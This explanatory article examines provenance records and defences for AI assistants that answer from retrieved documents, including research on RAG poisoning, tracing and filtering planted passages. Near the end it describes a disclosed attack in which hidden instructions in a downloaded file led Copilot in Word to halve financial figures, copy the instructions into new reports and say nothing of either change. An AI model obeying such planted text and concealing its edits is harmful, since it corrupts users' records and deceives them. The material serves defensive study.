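Several different records go by the name of provenance, and it's easy to mistake one for another. Suppose a company's leave policy states that parents get 20 weeks. An employee asks the assistant about parental leave and gets that figure, with the policy as the source. Four records could exist for this one passage:

| Record | Sample entry | What it proves | What it leaves open |
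|---|---|---|---|
| Citation written by the model | "20 weeks (Leave policy)" | The model wrote the document's name | Whether the search found the document, and whether the document supports the answer |
| Retrieval log | 3 March, 10:14: Leave policy, version 3, passage 7, second place | The passage was in the prompt | Whether the model used it |
| Edit history | Version 3, 12 January: account "mosei" changed 18 weeks to 20 | That account saved the change | Who was using the account, and where the figure came from |
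| Cryptographic signature | HR's key, applied to the text of version 3 | Someone with HR's key signed exactly this text | Whether the figure is right |

The log and the edit history prove these things only if nobody has tampered with them. A signature is harder to fake. To sign a document, a program computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the text, and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature.

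The citation is the weakest of the four, although it's often the only one the reader sees. A model writes citations the same way it writes the rest of its answer, so it can name a document that the search never returned. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long trial, run by a team at Bloomberg, of a workplace assistant with 55 users and about 4,000 questions. Some answers included plausible web addresses that weren't among the retrieved sources. Others cited a real document that didn't contain the claim, a problem the team calls citation drift.

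The researchers then put about 500 of the questions to two Llama models from 2024. When they simply asked for citations, 31% of the smaller model's answers and 18% of the larger model's cited a page that the search hadn't retrieved. When they required a citation after every sentence, the rates rose to 54% and 23%.

Their remedy takes the checking away from the model. The model first copies out the passages it wants to use, word for word. An ordinary program then computes how much of each passage $p$ appears in the cited document $d$:

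$$\mathrm{overlap}(p, d) = \frac{|G_5(p) \cap G_5(d)|}{|G_5(p)|}$$

$G_5$ is the set of all five-word sequences in a text. The program keeps a passage if the overlap is above 0.7 and trims it to the matching part if the overlap is lower. If nothing matches, the program searches the other retrieved documents for the passage and either corrects the citation or drops the passage. The model writes its answer from the remaining text.

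With this check, no answer cited a page that the search hadn't retrieved. The share of answers citing at least one document chosen by experts rose from 52% to 77% with the smaller model and from 73% to 93% with the larger one. But the check only compares wording, so a planted lie passes easily because it is in the planted document.

### ContextNest and the vendors' logs

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) proposes an open standard that connects the retrieval log to the edit history. Sulpovar's company develops the software. Each document has a header with its author, version, status and hash, and an assistant can read only documents whose status is "published". In the stricter of two modes, someone other than the author has to approve each version. The default mode approves new documents automatically.

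Whenever an assistant reads a document, ContextNest logs the document's address, version, author and last edit, along with the time it was read. It also logs the number of the current *checkpoint*, a record of which version of each document was in force. An auditor could then work out what the assistant read six months ago, even if the document has changed since.

To reveal tampering, ContextNest links the versions of a document in a *hash chain*. In slightly simplified notation, the chain value for version $n$ is

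$$c_n = \mathrm{SHA256}(c_{n-1} : h_n : n : a_n : t_n)$$

where SHA256 is a standard hash function, $h_n$ is the hash of the version's content, $a_n$ is the editor and $t_n$ is the time of the edit. If someone secretly changes version 3, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later value in the chain.

Computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who can rewrite the whole store can alter a record and recalculate every later value, and the chain will look intact. Sulpovar and colleagues claim that the chain exposes tampering by someone with write access to the histories, but they also concede that such a person can change the content and the hashes together. Their claim holds only if someone keeps a trusted copy of a recent chain value where the attacker can't reach it. They planned a test with six kinds of tampering but hadn't run it when they published.

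Researchers tested whether ContextNest, which selects documents by their tags, keeps outdated text out of answers. For six documents, they wrote archived versions that contradicted the current ones, then asked 30 questions about the contradictions. Answers were right 97% of the time with ContextNest. An ordinary keyword search scored 93% with the archived versions in its index and 90% without them.

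These percentages amount to 29, 28 and 27 correct answers. The keyword search did slightly better with the outdated documents than without them, so those documents can't explain most of the gap, although at least one wrong answer came from an archived version. ContextNest also had an advantage because each question came with tags that pointed to the right document, which an employee typing a question wouldn't supply. The researchers present the test as a demonstration, not a benchmark.

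In another test, the researchers ran 50 questions 20 times each over 1,060 invented documents. Tags and keyword search returned the same documents every time. An embedding search that used a common shortcut returned varying documents for 40 of the 50 questions, and two runs shared only 61% of their documents on average. The researchers partly caused this variation by rebuilding the index in a different order every five runs and choosing a fast, imprecise search setting. Still, an investigator who repeats a search months later may not get the passages that the model originally received, so the system should log those passages when it retrieves them.

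Major vendors keep such logs, but without cryptographic protection. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September review of ways to govern AI systems in use, examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and AWS Bedrock. All four offer retrieval with citations or source tracking, but none offers cryptographic provenance for the collections their systems search, so a customer can't use the vendor's records to prove that nobody has altered a retrieved passage. The review also rated this kind of logging against 12 combinations of adversary and skill level, and found it partly effective in four, inadequate in two and not applicable in six.

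The documentation dates from 22 May 2026, and the review covers AWS in less detail than the other three. It leaves out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as too similar to OpenAI's own, so the finding doesn't extend to Copilot.

A customer could sign documents before uploading them, but the signature covers a whole document and the search returns only passages. The customer would have to sign each passage separately, or look up the original document and check that it contains the passage.

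### Ranking, tracing and removing

An operator can use provenance to rank some sources below others. In the earlier invented example about parental leave, five planted texts scored between 0.80 and 0.88, while the real policy scored 0.82. If the operator multiplies the score of everything from outside HR by 0.9, the best planted text drops to 0.79 and the policy ranks first. But the next HR page scores only 0.74, so four planted texts stay in the top five and the model would still receive them along with the policy.

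Excluding every source outside HR would remove the planted texts, but it would have the same drawback as answering only from the finance folder. An operator could also exclude documents by date, approval status or, for a public wiki, edit history.

Tracing starts when a user reports a wrong answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracing system called RAGForensics. It takes the question and the reported answer, retrieves the top five passages, and asks a language model whether each one supports that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It sets aside the passages that do and searches again without them. Once it has found five passages that don't support the answer, it removes the passages it set aside from the knowledge base.

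The researchers tested RAGForensics on two versions of PoisonedRAG and on an attack with planted instructions, using 50 successful attacks of each type on each of three question sets. It classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of passages correctly, missing at most 3.2% of planted texts and wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of clean ones.

Asking the answering model which passages it had used worked less well, missing 17% to 33% of PoisonedRAG's texts. The model's account may still have been accurate. When five planted texts make the same claim, a model can correctly name three of them as the source of its answer, but the other two would stay in the knowledge base.

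An attacker who knows about RAGForensics can try to fool the model it uses to check texts. The researchers tested this by adding to each planted text either a sentence stating that the text supported the correct answer or the correct answer itself. RAGForensics still missed at most 4.7% of the planted texts.

The method can't trace attacks meant to cause random errors, because the wrong answer reveals too little about which text caused it. It also searches only the current knowledge base, so it finds nothing if the attacker has already deleted the document, as in one of the ConfusedPilot attacks. A retrieval log that keeps the text of each passage would still contain the passages that were retrieved. But the log would also store users' questions, and an employee planning a family may not want her employer to have a record of her questions about parental leave.

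False reports could be a larger problem, because Zhang and colleagues assume that users report only wrong answers. If an attacker reported the correct figure of 20 weeks as an error, RAGForensics would presumably flag the leave policy itself, because the checking model is instructed to ignore the truth. A person should therefore confirm the error before the system deletes anything.

Removing everything from one account is the natural next step, because whoever planted one passage may have planted others that nobody has asked about yet. If the index stores an account name with each passage, the operator can remove all of that account's text at once. The operator can also use the retrieval log to list every answer that drew on those passages, so that the company can warn the people who received them.

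Removing an attacker's text is simple when one person wrote the whole file. On a shared page, restoring the version before the attacker's edit also undoes every correction colleagues have made since. ContextNest doesn't solve this because it names one author per version, not per sentence. A connector that saves everything under its own account can cause a worse mistake, because removing that account's text would empty the index. Since most of a dishonest employee's documents may be good, it seems safer to hide them all first and restore the good ones after a review.

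### Comparing what the sources claim

Some defences compare the retrieved passages with each other and discard those that disagree with the rest. This doesn't require knowing who wrote each passage. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) describes one such defence.

RAGSentinel uses a second, separate model. It records that model's internal state, a long list of numbers, after the model reads the question alone ($h_0$) and again after it reads the question with passage $i$ ($h_i$). The difference $h_i - h_0$ reflects what the passage added. All the passages are about the same subject, so RAGSentinel subtracts their average difference, which leaves a list $z_i$ for what is particular to each passage. It then finds the geometric median of these lists, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

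$$c = \arg\min_x \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert x - z_i \rVert$$

A few extreme values can pull an average a long way, but they affect a median much less as long as they make up less than half of the values. RAGSentinel drops passages that point in a very different direction from $c$ or from their nearest neighbours, and passes on at most half of the original set (rounded up).

In the main experiments, the search returned ten passages, one of them planted. Across three attacks, three question sets and three models with seven or eight billion parameters, the attack success rate was 3% to 11% with the defence, compared with 24% to 65% without one. With two planted passages, the rate stayed below 14%. The defence failed as the planted passages approached half of the ten, and with five planted, the system answered only 31% of the Natural Questions targets correctly.

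Quan and colleagues call the loss of accuracy in normal use negligible, which seems too generous. Without any attack, RAGSentinel lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions, from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO. The other two models lost at most six points. The defence also increased the time per question from about half a second to about one second.

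The paper includes a proof that RAGSentinel removes every planted passage if fewer than half of the passages are planted, the honest ones resemble each other closely enough, and the planted ones differ enough from them. An operator can't check these conditions for a real question without already knowing which passages are planted.

A passage can also disagree with the others because it's the only one up to date. Suppose HR raises parental leave from 18 weeks to 20, but four older pages still give the old figure. The new policy is the outlier, and a filter that favors the majority view may drop it. The edit history would help in this case, because it shows which page HR approved most recently.

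### Counting authors instead of passages

RAGSentinel treats each passage as an independent source, so an attacker with a single account can create a majority. Suppose a search returns five passages about parental leave. If one attacker wrote three that give the figure as 10 weeks, and two honest authors each wrote one that gives it as 20, the attacker's figure has the majority.

| What the system counts | For 10 weeks | For 20 weeks | Winner |
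|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 3 | 2 | Attacker |
| Authors | 1 | 2 | Honest authors |
| Authors, if the attacker uses three accounts | 3 | 2 | Attacker |

If the system counts authors, the attacker needs extra accounts as well as extra passages. How much protection this gives depends on how hard accounts are to get. They are very easy to get on most public wikis, and a stranger can send email from any number of addresses. Inside a company, each account normally belongs to a real employee, so the attacker would have to steal two more accounts or persuade two colleagues to help.

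The count also fails if an attacker can forge authors' names, as GitHub commenters could with Ask Astro.

An operator could combine the two methods by keeping only the best passage from each author before comparing them. In the example, that would leave three passages, only one of them planted, so the planted text would again be in the minority. But it would also discard useful text when one expert has written most of a company's material on a subject. A majority of authors can also be wrong about something that only one department decides, as when two sales staff misremember the leave policy and their passages outnumber HR's.

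### Accurate records that mislead

If Eve, the saleswoman in the ConfusedPilot example, stole Alice's password and changed the figures in Alice's sales report, the provenance records would correctly show that the change came from Alice's account, but not that Eve was using it. A system that ranks managers' documents above those of junior staff would also rank Eve's figures higher, and the company might blame Alice for them.

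Sulpovar and colleagues leave impersonation and reviewers who approve a falsehood outside the scope of ContextNest. Their rule that a second person must approve each version still helps, because Eve would have to deceive a reviewer or steal another account. A signature helps only if Alice's password doesn't also give access to her signing key. Once the company knows when the theft happened, it can use the edit history to reverse the changes made after that date and keep Alice's earlier work.

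An honest author who copies a falsehood is harder to deal with. For example, a supplier's report falsely claims that the supplier holds a security certificate, and a purchasing manager copies the claim into her company's list of approved vendors. The edit history accurately shows that she added it, and RAGForensics could correctly trace a wrong answer to her list. But removing everything she has written would delete years of good work and leave the supplier's report in the index. To trace the claim back to the report, an investigator needs a note of where she found it, which she may have been too busy to write down.

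Copying also distorts a count of authors. If three honest colleagues repeat the supplier's claim in their own documents, the system counts three authors for a claim that came from one source. The supplier can then outvote two people who checked the certificate, even if it creates no false accounts.

### When the assistant writes the next source

Assistants can do this copying themselves. On 28 July 2026, Håkon Måløy disclosed an attack on Copilot in Word that exploits this, in the post *Context Collapse, Part 3* on his blog, En Klype Salt. In his example, an employee preparing a financial report downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. The file contains hidden instructions. When she asks Copilot to draft her report with the analysis as a source, Copilot changes the company's figures and copies the hidden instructions into the new report.

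The Hacker News reports that in Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure, added the instructions to the finished file in white eight-point text, and didn't mention either change. The model could still read the white text. Måløy then started another drafting session without the original analysis, attaching only the affected first-quarter report. Copilot halved the figures in the second-quarter draft too and copied the instructions into it.

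Each step in the attack's spread requires a user to ask Copilot to draft or edit something, with an affected file among the sources. The user doesn't always choose that file. In one test, Copilot searched the user's OneDrive for a quarterly report and picked up the malicious analysis from outside the folder that held the other sources.

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. It then made two changes:

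- On 3 April, it launched a new feature called Edit with Copilot, which blocked the original wording of the attack. On 9 April, Måløy got the attack working again with a different task in the instructions.
- On 14 July, it upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. A day later, Måløy reproduced the whole chain with modified instructions on the newer GPT-5.6.

He wrote that the weakness was still exploitable when he published, so he withheld the full text of the instructions. Microsoft confirmed the original report, which makes his account more credible, but the claim that the attack survived both changes rests on his own tests. The Hacker News found no separate Microsoft advisory and no entry in the public databases of software flaws, and the disclosure doesn't report any real attacks. Both accounts date from the time of the disclosure, and Microsoft may have made further changes since.

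Måløy doubts that blocking particular wordings can solve the problem. A model has to read a document to judge whether it's malicious, so, as he puts it, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection". He advises users to review outside documents before giving them to Copilot and to check its drafts before sharing them. Comparing a draft with the original accounts should reveal halved figures, though a reader would probably miss the white text.

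The attack also shows how ordinary provenance records can fail to lead back to the original source of an error. Suppose a director gets a wrong answer from the second-quarter report. The report's edit history names the employee who saved it. If the finance department signed the file, the signature proves only that nobody has changed the halved figures since then. The log of the drafting session lists the first-quarter report as a source, and that report is an ordinary internal document by a trusted colleague. To trace the error back to the market analysis, an investigator also needs the log of the session in which Copilot wrote the first-quarter report.

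If each new document carried a list of its sources, an investigator could trace the second-quarter report back to the market analysis, then find every other document based on the same file. ContextNest has a field for such a list, used when someone turns data from an outside service into a permanent document. The software would have to write the list rather than the model, because hidden instructions could cause the model to omit a source. Måløy's instructions presented copying the hidden text as a source-tracking requirement.

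A system could also use the list to count original sources. Three affected reports saved by three employees look like the work of three independent authors, although a single attacker is behind all of them. The count would show that all three depend on the same market analysis. However, many honest reports also share a source, such as the company's own accounts, and counting them as one would ignore what their authors checked or added.

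Errors can get into the index without an attacker. If an assistant misreads a figure while summarising a meeting and somebody saves the summary, the search can retrieve the mistake for the next person who asks. A company could keep assistant-written documents out of the index, but as more employees draft with an assistant, that would exclude a growing share of its current documents. It could instead index them only after someone has checked them against their sources, but checking uses up some of the time the assistant saved.
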